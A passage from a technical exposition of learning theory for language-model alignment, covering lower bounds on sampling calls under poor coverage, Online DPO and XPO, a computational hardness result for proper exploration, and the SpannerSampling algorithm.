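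It remains to bound the chance that a question on this list would get a real answer. A reward query names one string, and the string is y* with probability at most 1/(Y − 1). For a sampling call, let q be the largest chance, over all permitted θ, that a draw from π_θ is y* when y* and θ* are random. Adding up the chances gives

3/4 ≤ 1/2 + T_comp · q + T_data/(Y − 1).

When T_data is below Y/8 and Y is at least 9, the last term is less than 0.141. So T_comp · q must exceed 0.109, which means T_comp must exceed roughly 1/(9q). The remaining step is to show that q is small.

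### Why a guessed parameter hardly helps

Write s for the overlap ⟨θ, θ*⟩, which lies between −1 and 1. A strong call with parameter θ returns the hidden response with probability

π_θ(y*) = p₀ · exp(s/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ · exp(s/β)).

With no overlap, this probability is p₀, the same as for a draw from the base policy. With an overlap of up to β, the exponential is at most e, so the probability is at most about 2.7 times p₀. Only a larger overlap can raise the probability much above p₀.

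In two dimensions, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough to get a large overlap. θ* always lies within 60 degrees of one of them, so the overlap for that direction is at least 0.5. With β = 0.05 and p₀ = 1/10,000, the formula then gives y* a probability of at least 69 per cent, so a few strong calls replace 10,000 draws from the base policy.

This fails in high dimensions because two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The squares of the d entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so a typical entry has size 1/√d. By symmetry, the overlap of a fixed unit vector with a random one has the same distribution as a single entry of the random one. By a classical theorem, √d times this overlap approaches a standard normal variable as d grows. *Spherical Discrepancy Minimization and Algorithmic Lower Bounds for Covering the Sphere* (2019) uses this theorem to compare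 regions of a sphere with regions of ordinary space. For d = 8,000, the typical overlap is 0.011. An overlap of 0.05 is about 4.5 standard deviations out and occurs about four times in a million, yet it multiplies the chance of y* by only 2.7. An even chance of getting y* requires an overlap of about 0.46, which has probability below 10^-400.

The proof needs a bound that holds exactly for every d. The unit vectors whose overlap with θ exceeds β form a spherical cap, like the region around the North Pole, and for θ of length 1 the cap's share of the sphere is at most exp(−β²d/2). Foster and colleagues cite a 2012 note by Tomasz Tkocz for this bound, but it also has a short proof. The line segments from the centre of the sphere to the cap form a solid cone with a rounded end, which takes up the same share of the unit ball as the cap does of the sphere. This cone lies inside the ball of radius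 √(1 − β²) around the point βθ. To check this, write a point of the cone as tx, where x is a unit vector in the cap and t is between 0 and 1. Its squared distance to βθ is t² − 2tβ⟨x, θ⟩ + β², which is at most t² − 2tβ² + β². This bound is largest at t = 0 or t = 1, where it equals β² or 1 − β², and both are at most 1 − β² because β is at most 1/2. The smaller ball has (1 − β²)^(d/2) times the volume of the unit ball, so the cap's share of the sphere is at most this factor, which is at most exp(−β²d/2).

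A parameter shorter than 1 has an even smaller chance of an overlap above β. Putting the two cases together,

q ≤ e · p₀ + exp(−β²d/2).

So 1/q is at least a constant times the smaller of 1/p₀ and exp(β²d/2). By the choice of p₀, 1/p₀ is the smaller of C* and exp(1/(2β)), which gives the three terms of the theorem.

### The bound in numbers

In the first row of the table, β = 0.05, C* = 10,000 and d = 8,000, which is exactly β⁻³. The hidden response has base probability 1/10,000, and the optimal policy produces it 99.998 per cent of the time. The theorem requires T_comp to be of order 10,000.

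The constant hidden by "of order" can be calculated for this problem. Suppose the responses are strings of 100 tokens, so that Y is about 10^470. Then neither the blind copy nor any realistic number of reward queries has a noticeable chance of hitting y*, and the sum above becomes almost exactly 3/4 ≤ T_comp · q. The proof bounds q by 2.718 × 0.0001 + 0.000045, or about 0.00032, so the algorithm needs at least about 2,400 sampling calls.

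The true value of q is smaller. The average of exp(s/β) over random directions is close to exp(1/(2β²d)), here exp(1/40), or 1.025. Choosing a random direction thus raises the chance of y* from 0.0001 to 0.0001025, so any algorithm needs at least about 7,300 calls to succeed. About 13,900 draws from the base policy are enough to see y* with probability 3/4, so the strong oracle can reduce the number of calls on this problem by at most about half.

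The same calculation shows that the first term of the theorem is far below the number of calls an algorithm needs. At d = 2,000, the table gives a bound of 12, but a random direction improves the odds by a factor of only exp(1/(2β²d)) ≈ 1.105, so an algorithm needs about 6,800 calls. Even at d = 100, where the theorem's bound is about 1, a random direction improves the odds only about sevenfold, which leaves roughly 1,000 calls. The condition d ≥ β⁻³ comes from how the proof handles the cap, and the problem becomes hard at a much lower dimension.

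### After the hidden response appears

On the same problem, an algorithm that first reads the features needs only two scores as feedback, one for the null response and one for y*, as in the earlier example with one good answer.

The two scores differ by 1, so ⟨θ*, φ(y*)⟩ must equal 1. Both vectors have length at most 1, so their inner product can be 1 only if they are the same unit vector. The algorithm therefore knows that θ* equals φ(y*) and can return the optimal policy. It uses two reward queries and needs a budget of about 13,900 sampling calls to succeed three times in four.

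As y* becomes rarer, the number of sampling calls grows in proportion, but the algorithm still needs only two scores. Noise in the scores increases the number of scores needed but not the number of sampling calls, since the algorithm can ask for the same two scores again and average them.

The gap also appears outside this toy problem, because XPO, an algorithm by Xie and colleagues, has a feedback bound of order d² log(1/δ)/ε², which does not contain C_cov. Poor coverage therefore need not increase the number of feedback queries, but by Theorem 2.1 it must increase the number of sampling calls unless the algorithm may query the reward oracle on about an eighth of all possible strings. In that case it can avoid sampling calls, because once the reward oracle has confirmed a guess of y*, the policy that always answers y* is within 1/4 of the optimum (within about one millionth in the numerical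 example).

### Limits of the bound

The theorem concerns algorithms that must work on every problem with coverage up to C*, so a particular problem with C_cov = 10,000 may take far fewer than 10,000 calls. The hidden-response problem is hard because nothing the algorithm observes before drawing y* helps to find it, and a single hint can change that. Suppose we add a mediocre response to the numerical example, with base probability 0.1, reward 0.1 and features equal to 0.1 times θ*. C_cov stays just under 10,000, but the mediocre response turns up after about ten draws. Its score exceeds the null response's by 0.1, which is only possible if θ* is ten times the mediocre response's features. The algorithm then makes a strong call with that parameter, which almost certainly returns y*, for a total of about eleven calls and two scores.

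Many real tasks presumably lie between these two cases. A partly correct program often earns partial reward and shares features with a full solution. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects gives no partial reward, so the hidden-response problem is a better model of that task.

Using a single prompt makes the theorem stronger, because the difficulty can't come from handling many prompts at once. It also hides a weakness of C_cov as a measure. A prompt that comes up once in a thousand times can determine C_cov, although ignoring it would lower average reward by at most 0.001. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, credit Foster and colleagues with showing that efficient exploration needs coverage, but also object that the definition of coverage ignores how likely the final model has to be to answer correctly.

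Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's own lower bound is on the number of labels (reward queries). They assume that each prompt has one correct response, which gets a reward of 1 while all others get 0, and that some weight vector scores each correct token above its alternatives by a margin γ. On prompts where the base model gives the correct response with probability α, a variant of policy gradient (a standard method that shifts probability towards rewarded responses) reaches probability 1 − ε with about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that this is essentially the best possible. So when the correct response is rare, their setting requires many labels, while the example above requires only two. The likely reason is that their all-or-nothing reward is not a linear function of the features, so the reward for one response gives little information about the rewards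 for others.

The bound also holds only for an oracle that returns features but not log-probabilities. With exact log-probabilities, an algorithm can recover θ* in d + 1 calls, and how much this helps depends on the problem. In the numerical example it takes 8,001 calls, which saves few calls, if any. With β = 0.03, d = 40,000 and C* = 1,000,000, it takes 40,001 calls, while an algorithm that sees only features needs at least about 740,000.

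The theorem also does not imply that any particular language model has poor coverage. Coverage has to be measured, and Foster and colleagues cite several experiments in which pre-trained models covered the tasks of interest well.

Good coverage does not guarantee that a given training method will be fast. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure coverage by the expected number of draws needed to get an optimal response, averaged over prompts instead of maximised. On the hidden-response problem this is 1/p₀, practically the same as C_cov. They study REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, on a problem with one prompt where the base model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. Average reward rises at every step, but in the first phase of training the probability of an optimal response collapses, and the expected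 number of draws grows to exp(c/√ε), where c stays between two positive constants. The gradient then almost vanishes, and the method needs at least on the order of that many steps to recover. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause.

A KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak for the final policy to come within ε of the highest reward, and such a weak penalty has little effect until the policy has already collapsed. Huang and colleagues find that repeatedly resetting the penalty's reference point to the latest policy helps. For linear softmax policies, they prove that the base model's coverage governs the total number of samples and gradient steps that several methods with such resets need.

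## Can a better training objective avoid the cost?

An alignment algorithm usually turns feedback into a new policy by minimising a training objective, so the natural way to improve the algorithm is to improve the objective. By Theorem 2.1, no objective can remove the need for extra sampling calls when coverage is poor. A good one might still remove the need for extra feedback queries. XPO (exploratory preference optimisation) does this in theory, but its objective may be very hard to minimise.

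### Online DPO pays for coverage twice

Online DPO, the simplest method in the framework, keeps every pair of responses it has scored. For each earlier prompt x it has responses y₁ and y₂ with scores r₁ and r₂. It picks the θ that minimises the sum over earlier prompts of

(⟨θ, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)⟩ − (r₁ − r₂))².

This is ordinary linear regression, which a computer solves quickly. The algorithm then draws and scores two responses from π_θ and repeats the fit. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration, because the algorithm collects feedback on whatever its current policy produces. In active exploration, an algorithm picks responses because their scores would be informative.

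In the example with one good answer, the base policy gives that answer with probability 0.001. Until it appears, every pair consists of two bad answers with the same features, which give the regression no information about θ. If the algorithm leaves θ at zero until then, it needs about 500 prompts, or 1,000 scores, to draw the good answer. An algorithm that read the features first would need only two scores. Because Online DPO scores every response it draws, poor coverage increases the number of labels it needs as well as the number of sampling calls.

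Xie and colleagues prove that Online DPO can need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Their Proposition 2.1 covers a case with only two possible responses and β below about 0.087. For some base policy, Online DPO can run for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds and, with constant probability, every policy it produces still falls short of the optimum by at least 1/8. At β = 0.01 that is about 134,000 rounds, and at β = 0.005 about 36 billion. Foster and colleagues summarise the result as a lower bound on T_data of order min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}, the same expression as in the informal version of their own bound on T_comp. Standard arguments give a loosely matching guarantee that Online DPO succeeds with a number of scores polynomial in d, R_max, C_cov and 1/ε.

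Xie and colleagues mention a separate problem with drawing both responses from the current policy, which can arise even when coverage is good. Suppose the base policy gives a good and a bad answer with equal probability. A noisy rater scores the good answer 1 with probability 0.7 and the bad answer 1 with probability 0.3; all other scores are 0. With β = 0.05, the optimal policy almost always gives the good answer, and C_cov is about 2. But in 9 per cent of runs, the first pair that contains both answers has a score of 0 for the good answer and 1 for the bad one. The regression then puts the good answer's reward 1 below the bad one's, and the new policy gives the good answer about twice in a billion draws. From then on, practically every pair consists of two bad answers, so the algorithm has no data to correct the mistake.

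Offline alignment, in which all the scored responses come from the base policy, also needs more feedback when that policy's coverage of good responses is poor. If the good response is missing from the data, the scores are the same whichever response is the good one, and no objective can make up for that. Foster and colleagues note that in guarantees for offline methods and hybrid methods (which combine existing data with new feedback), the amount of feedback needed depends on coefficients similar to C_cov.

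### The optimism term in XPO

XPO makes two changes to Online DPO. It draws only the first response from the current policy and takes the second from the base policy, which prevents the trap just described. It also adds a term to the objective. In the version for scores, it minimises

α · Σ log π_θ(y₂ | x) + Σ (⟨θ, φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)⟩ − (r₁ − r₂))²,

where both sums run over earlier prompts and α > 0 sets the strength of the new term. Since the algorithm minimises this expression, the first sum favours policies that move probability away from responses the base policy has already produced.

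This looks like a crude bonus for novelty, but the formula for the linear softmax policies gives it a more precise meaning:

log π_θ(y₂ | x) = log π_ref(y₂ | x) + (⟨θ, φ(x, y₂)⟩ − V_θ(x))/β.

Here V_θ(x) is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(⟨θ, φ(x, y)⟩/β) over responses y from the base policy. It equals the KL-regularised reward that the best policy would achieve on prompt x if ⟨θ, φ⟩ were the true reward. The objective subtracts V_θ(x), so among parameters that fit the scores about equally well, it selects one under which the best policy would do much better than the base policy's responses.

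Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the optimistic parameter is right, the algorithm earns a high reward. If it is wrong, the responses it leads to will get lower scores than it predicted, and the squared-error term will rule out that parameter in later rounds. Either way, the algorithm doesn't keep scoring responses whose rewards it can already predict well.

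Xie and colleagues bound the feedback XPO needs in terms of coverability, the smallest number C for which some distribution gives every response at least 1/C of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. The distribution can be anything, whereas C_cov uses the base policy. (Xie and colleagues also use the symbol C_cov, but for coverability.) With two possible responses, coverability is at most 2 even if the base policy gives one of them once in a trillion draws, because the distribution can give each response probability 1/2. For linear softmax policies with scores as feedback, their result gives the bound on T_data already mentioned, d² log(1/δ)/ε², up to logarithmic factors and powers of R_max.

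A bound can be large even if it doesn't depend on C_cov. With d = 8,000 and ε = 1/4, d²/ε² is about a billion, while passive exploration needs only about 10,000 scores when C_cov is 10,000. XPO's guarantee is better than passive exploration's only when C_cov exceeds d²/ε², though on a particular problem XPO may need far fewer scores than its guarantee.

### Where the sampling calls go

XPO draws two responses per prompt and scores both, so its T_comp seems to equal its T_data. Combined with a feedback bound that doesn't depend on C_cov, this would contradict Theorem 2.1.

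The hidden-response problem in that theorem's proof shows what the count omits. In its numerical example, the base policy produces the hidden response y* once in 10,000 draws, and only the features of y* reveal θ*.

On the first prompt, XPO almost certainly draws two null responses and gets two scores of 0. The squared error is then zero for every θ, so only the optimism term matters, and it is smallest when π_θ gives the null response as rarely as possible. Among parameters of length at most 1, θ* minimizes this term. XPO therefore selects the optimal policy after one prompt, draws y* on the second with probability 0.99998, and solves the problem with four scores.

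The objective is hard to minimise because computing V_θ requires the average of exp(⟨θ, φ⟩/β) over all responses of the base policy, including those the algorithm has never seen. On this problem, V_θ depends on ⟨θ, θ*⟩, and an algorithm that has seen only null responses has no information about θ*.

Gradient descent runs into the same problem. At θ = 0, the direction of steepest descent for the optimism term is a multiple of θ*, so a single exact gradient would reveal the answer. But the gradient's size is proportional to the probability of y*, and an algorithm that estimates the gradient from samples gets exactly zero until it samples y*. Minimising XPO's objective therefore requires the sampling calls that XPO appears to save.

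| Method | Scores | Sampling calls |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, or Online DPO with θ left at zero | about 13,900 | about 13,900 |
| XPO, if somebody else minimises the objective | 4 | at least 7,300, nearly all for the minimisation |
| Reading features before asking for scores | 2 | about 13,900 |

The figures are for a success probability of 3/4, and the 7,300 comes from the lower bound for this problem in the previous section.

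By Theorem 2.1, every algorithm must make many sampling calls, so a developer could still use XPO by estimating V_θ from those samples and minimising the resulting objective. If that minimisation worked, XPO would need few feedback queries and the fewest possible sampling calls. However, the objective can have many local minima, because it subtracts V_θ, which is convex in θ, from squared errors that are also convex in θ. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks.

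The objective does become convex when β is large compared with R_max. But Foster and colleagues note that Online DPO already uses feedback efficiently when β exceeds R_max, so XPO is not needed there.

### Proper exploration

Foster and colleagues show that the obstacle is not specific to XPO. They call an alignment algorithm proper if it draws every response it sends to the reward oracle from π_θ, for some permitted θ. The algorithm may use all earlier responses and scores to choose θ, but it must choose θ before it sees the new response, and it must then send that response to the oracle, whatever it is.

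Any method that minimises a loss over the policy class and gets feedback on samples from the resulting policy is proper, whatever the loss. Online DPO and XPO are proper (the base policy counts as a member of the class, with θ = 0). An algorithm that draws responses from the base policy and uses their features to select only the unusual ones for scoring is improper, because the scored responses no longer follow the distribution of any π_θ.

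Their Theorem 4.1 assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard but unproven conjecture. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses with three variables each. According to the conjecture, even algorithms that use random numbers need time exponential in the number of clauses. Under this assumption, no proper alignment algorithm can meet both of the following conditions on every problem with R_max = 1:

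- T_data is polynomial in d, 1/β, 1/ε and 1/δ.
- T_comp and the running time are polynomial in d, exp(1/β), 1/ε and 1/δ.

The second condition is permissive. C_cov never exceeds exp(1/β) when R_max is 1, so an algorithm can use resources equal to any fixed power of the worst possible coverage and will still fail. The theorem holds even when the algorithm has the strong sampling oracle.

Online DPO meets the second condition but not the first. XPO meets the first, so under the hypothesis it must fail the second. This settles a question Xie and colleagues left open. SpannerSampling, which the next section covers, meets both conditions but is improper.

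### A logic puzzle in the features

The proof turns a hard puzzle, Max-k-DNF, into an alignment problem. The puzzle has d variables, each either +1 or −1, and m clauses. Each clause requires particular values for up to k variables, for example "variable 1 is +1, variable 2 is −1 and variable 5 is +1", and is satisfied only if all of those variables have the required values. The aim is to find an assignment of values that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

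Foster and colleagues build the alignment problem as follows (for simplicity, let every clause name exactly k variables):

- There is one prompt, a null response, and one further response for each clause.
- The base policy gives the null response with probability 1 − exp(−1/β) and divides the remaining exp(−1/β) equally among the clauses.
- The features of a clause are its required values divided by k, with zeros for variables it does not name. The features of the null response are all zero.
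- The permitted parameters are all lists of d numbers between −1 and 1, and the true parameter θ* is an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

If θ is an assignment of +1s and −1s that satisfies a clause, then ⟨θ, φ⟩ is 1. The factor exp(1/β) in the softmax policy then cancels the factor exp(−1/β) in the base probability, and the clause gets weight 1/m. If any variable in the clause has the wrong sign, ⟨θ, φ⟩ is at most 1 − 1/k, and the weight is smaller by a factor of at least exp(1/(βk)).

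If β = 0.01 and k = 10, this factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. A policy whose θ satisfies 30 per cent of the clauses produces a clause response about 23 per cent of the time. A policy whose signs satisfy none produces one at most once in 22,000 draws, and the base policy almost never does.

A proper algorithm can use its many sampling calls to read the features of every clause, but it cannot choose a clause to have scored. It can only choose a θ and score what π_θ produces, which will be the null response unless the signs of θ satisfy a reasonable share of the clauses. So the algorithm has to make progress on the puzzle before it can learn anything about the reward.

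The proof assumes that a fast proper algorithm exists and uses it to solve the puzzle. The puzzle solver has all the clauses, so it can simulate the sampling oracle. It can't simulate the reward oracle, because the rewards depend on θ*, which the solver is trying to find. It therefore answers every reward query with 0, which is correct for the null response.

If the algorithm ever selects a θ whose policy produces clause responses with probability above 1/(4 · T_data), the signs of θ satisfy a share of the clauses of at least order 1/T_data, and the solver can read the assignment off them. Otherwise, all the scored responses are null with probability at least 3/4, so the zeros were probably correct. The algorithm's guarantee then applies, so its final policy must be close to optimal, and the solver can read a good assignment off the final parameter.

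Either way, the solver gets an approximate solution, but the approximation gets worse as T_data grows, which is why the theorem needs the condition on feedback. An algorithm allowed exp(1/β) scores could wait for the base policy to produce clause responses and learn θ* from their rewards without solving any puzzle.

Foster and colleagues then show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even this rough approximation takes a very long time. Their hard problems have 1/β of order log³ d, so exp(1/β) grows faster than any power of d. The more familiar conjecture that P ≠ NP would not rule out an algorithm that takes this long, so they need the stronger hypothesis, which does.

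### How this differs from the bound on sampling calls

Theorem 2.1 concerns information, so it holds even for an algorithm with an infinitely fast computer, and it depends on no conjecture. An infinitely fast computer would get around Theorem 4.1, which limits running time. On the puzzle problem, it could sample from the base policy until it had seen all the clauses, which takes about m · log m · exp(1/β) calls, then try all 2^d assignments and output the best one. Both its query counts would satisfy the conditions of Theorem 4.1. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would remove the support for Theorem 4.1 but would not affect Theorem 2.1.

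The conditional result is more robust in other ways. The proof of Theorem 2.1 fails if the sampling oracle also returns log-probabilities. The proof of Theorem 4.1 still works, because the puzzle solver can compute every probability itself and cannot compute only the rewards. The intermediate result behind Theorem 4.1 also holds for algorithms with enough time to list every possible response, since it allows time polynomial in the number of responses, so the difficulty does not come from how many there are.

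### What can be said for training objectives

Hardness results of this kind show that, in the worst case, no fast proper algorithm can solve the problem. The worst-case problems have features that encode a logic puzzle, and their β is very small. With d = 8,000, log³ d is about 726, so β would be near 0.001, ignoring constants. Nobody has shown that a language model's features have this structure, and people routinely train neural networks on non-convex objectives with good results. The theorem rules out a general guarantee for XPO, but it doesn't imply that XPO will fail on a given model.

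The theorem also restricts only how an algorithm explores. A developer may well want the final model to be an ordinary member of the policy class, and Foster and colleagues show that this requirement adds little difficulty. They sample responses from the final policy, whatever its form, and fit a linear softmax policy to them by maximum likelihood, which is a convex problem. This imitation step takes no reward queries of its own, although the original algorithm must be run with a somewhat smaller target error. Their proof uses the step after proper exploration, but it needs only samples from the final policy, so it should also work after improper exploration. Their bound on its running time is polynomial in the number of possible responses, so the bound is useful for the puzzle but not for free text.

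The experimental evidence for XPO is encouraging but limited. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a separate preference model in place of human raters. They compared XPO with the same procedure at α = 0, which removes the optimism term. On AlpacaEval 2, an automatic chat benchmark, XPO scored 29.35 and the version without optimism scored 27.33. On Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 percentage points between training runs with different random seeds, so both gaps are within that variation.

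They also compared XPO with a published model from a similar pipeline that generated eight responses per prompt and trained on the best and worst. XPO used only two responses per prompt. It scored higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1) but lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.35 against 31.7). XPO may therefore need fewer responses for similar performance, but a single run of each isn't enough to establish this.

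### Later bounds on feedback

Research since XPO has improved the feedback bounds in several ways. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) bounds regret, the sum of the policy's shortfalls over T rounds of learning. Earlier analyses gave regret of order √T. The paper proves regret of order log T for an optimistic algorithm called KL-UCB, with no condition on coverage. The number of scores needed to reach error ε then grows like 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε². At β = 0.05, this makes little difference for ε = 0.05, but for ε = 0.001 it reduces the number of scores from a million to 20,000, ignoring the dependence on d and logarithmic factors.

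The improvement comes from the KL penalty. Any policy falls short of the optimum by β times its KL divergence from π*. If the policy is the softmax policy for an estimated reward with small errors, the shortfall is roughly the variance of those errors divided by 2β, so it is proportional to the square of the error. After t rounds the squared error is typically of order d/t, and the total shortfall over T rounds is of order d · log T. Without the penalty, the shortfall would be proportional to the error itself, which is of order √(d/t), and the total would be of order √(dT).

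This argument requires the errors to be small on the responses the current policy produces, since those are the ones that get scored. Zhao and colleagues' algorithm, KL-UCB, uses optimism to ensure this. Their bound covers only feedback, and Foster and colleagues point out that KL-UCB is not computationally efficient in the sampling-oracle framework.

Logarithmic regret may not require optimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) analyses an algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that samples from the policy for its current estimate. With comparisons as feedback, its regret is of order log T, and in the offline setting it needs on the order of 1/ε comparisons. In the experiments, greedy sampling did about as well as more elaborate methods.

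This is passive exploration, which Xie and colleagues had proved needs exponentially many rounds. The two results are compatible because a bound of order log T does not specify how its constant depends on β. In the example with one good answer and β = 0.1, each round before the good answer appears adds about 0.313 to the regret. With two draws per round, the wait is about 500 rounds and adds about 157 in total. This total does not grow with T, so it can be included in the constant, but it grows in proportion to the rarity of the good answer.

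Theorem 2.1 leads to the same conclusion. A greedy algorithm that scores everything it draws makes as many feedback queries as sampling calls. Its bound on feedback queries is therefore also a bound on sampling calls, so the constant in that bound must contain a factor as large as the theorem requires.

The last improvement applies when the feedback consists of comparisons rather than scores. The original guarantee for XPO, which assumed the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, contains a factor of exp(2R_max) in the error, and so exp(4R_max) in the number of comparisons. This factor is unrelated to coverage or β, and it disappears when the feedback consists of scores. It arises because comparing responses with very unequal rewards gives little information about the size of the difference. If two rewards differ by 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and if they differ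 by 11, about once in 60,000. Distinguishing these cases takes hundreds of thousands of comparisons, whereas distinguishing a difference of 0 from a difference of 1 takes a few dozen, because the win rate falls from half to 27 per cent.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents SE-POPO, the first algorithm whose feedback bound avoids the exp(R_max) factor. This shows that the factor isn't intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, contrary to what Xie and colleagues had written. The paper also argues that the factor reflects a weakness in the earlier algorithms themselves, not just in their analysis. SE-POPO reduces the number of comparisons but not the number of sampling calls. Theorem 2.1 still applies to it, because an algorithm that receives exact scores, as in the hidden-response problem, could use them to simulate the comparisons.

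## Can an algorithm reach the sampling bound without asking for more feedback?

Poor coverage increases the number of scores online DPO needs, as well as the number of sampling calls. XPO needs few scores, but only if someone minimises its objective. For SpannerSampling, the main algorithm of Foster and colleagues, poor coverage increases only the number of sampling calls. The algorithm draws many responses from the base policy and uses their features to query the reward oracle only on responses unlike those it has already scored. In the example with one good answer, a single feature made it obvious which responses were new, but with d features and noisy scores, the algorithm needs a rule for deciding which responses count as new.

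### Choosing which pairs to score

Only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter, so SpannerSampling works with pairs. For two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, let v = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′) be the difference of their features. The true difference in reward is then ⟨θ*, v⟩. From the pairs it has scored so far, the algorithm builds the d × d matrix

A = λI + (the sum of v vᵀ over the scored pairs),

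where I is the identity matrix and λ = (R_max/B)² is a small starting value. The uncertainty of a new pair is

u(v) = √(vᵀA⁻¹v).

u(v) is small when many scored pairs point in the same direction as v, and large when none do. With high probability, a least-squares fit to the scores predicts the reward difference of any pair to within s · u(v), where s is about R_max√d, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm sets its threshold at ν = β/s, so whenever u(v) is at most ν, the predicted difference is off by at most β. This error is harmless because softmax policies use the weight exp(reward/β), which an error of β changes by a factor of at most e.

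The spanner phase then runs as follows:

1. Receive a prompt.
2. Draw two responses from the base policy and compute u(v).
3. If u(v) exceeds ν, query the reward oracle on both responses, add the pair to A and go on to the next prompt.
4. Otherwise discard the pair and draw another, up to T_span pairs for this prompt.

After T_prompt prompts, the scored pairs form the spanner, a small set that covers the directions the optimal policy uses.

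### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the prompt is always the same and the base policy gives three kinds of answer. Plain bad answers have features (0, 0) and probability 0.899, long bad answers have features (1, 0) and probability 0.1, and the good answer has features (0, 1) and probability 0.001. Let λ = 1 and ν = 0.5, so the algorithm scores a pair when u(v)² is above 0.25.

At the start, A is the identity matrix. A pair with one plain and one long answer has v = (1, 0) or (−1, 0), so u(v)² = 1, and the algorithm scores it. This raises the first diagonal entry of A to 2. The next such pair has u(v)² = 1/2 and the one after that 1/3, so the algorithm scores both. The fourth has u(v)² = 1/4, which is no longer above the threshold. Pairs of a plain and a good answer go the same way along the second direction. In a typical run of 5,000 pairs, the counts are:

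| Answers in the pair | Expected number | Number scored |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the same kind | 4,091 | 0 |
| Plain and long | 899 | 3 |
| Plain and good | 9 | 3 |
| Long and good | 1 | 1 |

The pair in the last row has v = (1, −1) or its negative. Once the algorithm has scored three pairs in each of the other directions, this pair's uncertainty is u(v)² = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, so the algorithm scores it even though both kinds of answer have appeared before. Altogether, the algorithm draws 10,000 responses and requests 14 scores.

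A threshold of 0.5 keeps the numbers small but is too large for the guarantee. With β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, ν² should be about β²/d = 0.005, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm then scores about 200 pairs in each direction, and it has to draw about 110,000 pairs to get 200 that combine a plain answer with the good one. If the good answer were ten times as rare, the algorithm would have to draw about 1.1 million pairs but would still score only about 200 in that direction.

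### Why the spanner stays small

The determinant of A limits the number of pairs the algorithm scores, regardless of how many it draws. Adding a pair to A multiplies the determinant by 1 + u(v)², and the algorithm adds a pair only if u(v) exceeds ν. After k scored pairs, the determinant has therefore grown by a factor of at least (1 + ν²)^k.

But the determinant cannot grow that fast for long. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so v has length at most 2, and each pair adds at most 4 to the sum of the diagonal entries. For a given sum, the determinant is largest when A stretches all d directions equally, so it is at most (λ + 4k/d)^d, which is only polynomial in k. Both can be true only if

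k · log(1 + ν²) ≤ d · log(1 + 4k/(dλ)).

This limits k to the order of d/ν², up to logarithmic factors. Theorists call this the elliptic potential argument, because A describes an ellipsoid and the determinant measures its size. In the two-dimensional example, the condition is 1.25^k ≤ (1 + 2k)², which holds for k = 39 and fails from k = 40 on, so the spanner never has more than 39 pairs, even after ten billion draws.

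### How many draws make the spanner reliable

The spanner has to cover the responses the optimal policy gives, but the algorithm can only test it on draws from the base policy. Suppose the algorithm draws 10,000 pairs for a prompt and finds none with uncertainty above the threshold. With 95 per cent confidence, uncertain pairs then make up less than 0.03 per cent of the base policy's pairs. If the first response comes from the optimal policy instead, the share can be up to C_cov times as large, or 29 per cent for C_cov = 957. After a million pairs without an uncertain one, this limit falls to 0.29 per cent. T_span must therefore be many times C_cov, but the extra draws lead to no extra scores.

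The algorithm also needs enough prompts, since a new prompt may bring responses in new directions. Each time it finds an uncertain pair on a prompt, it adds a pair to the spanner, which has a maximum size. If T_prompt is much larger than this maximum, the algorithm can have found uncertain pairs on only a small share of prompts. Every scored pair makes A larger and never raises the uncertainty of another pair, so the finished spanner is at least as good as it was on average during the phase.

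Earlier work on linear bandits used a stronger kind of spanner, one that covers every possible response. Foster and colleagues drop this requirement for computational reasons and require only that the spanner cover most of what the optimal policy produces. Covering every response with a sampling oracle would be infeasible, because the algorithm would have to find responses that the base policy almost never gives.

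### Exploring with a truncated reward

The exploration phase takes T_exp rounds. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. Fit θ by least squares to all the scores so far, including those from the spanner.
2. Receive a new prompt x and draw a comparison response y′ from the base policy.
3. For any candidate response y, predict its advantage over y′ as ⟨θ, v⟩ if u(v) is at most ν, and as zero otherwise. Here u(v) uses the matrix A from the end of the spanner phase.
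4. Draw y from the policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(predicted advantage/β), using SoftmaxSampler, the rejection sampler described earlier.
5. Query the reward oracle on y and y′ and add the pair to the data.

The resulting policy is truncated because step 3 cuts off the predicted reward wherever the spanner gives it too little support. In those directions, the algorithm treats y and y′ as equally good.

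In this phase, the algorithm explores passively, as Online DPO does. It scores whatever its current policy produces, with no novelty bonus and no optimism. Unlike Online DPO, it starts after the spanner phase has found and scored the directions that good responses use.

The spanner alone gives predictions accurate to within β, and the analysis below shows that this limits the shortfall from prediction errors to about β. That is nearly enough when the target ε is larger than β, so the exploration phase matters most when ε is smaller than β.

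### Why truncation keeps the sampling affordable

Rejection sampling is practical only if the largest ratio of the current policy's probabilities to the base policy's is small. A wrong estimate of θ can make that ratio huge, as in the earlier example of gibberish, a worthless string that the base policy produces once in a million draws.

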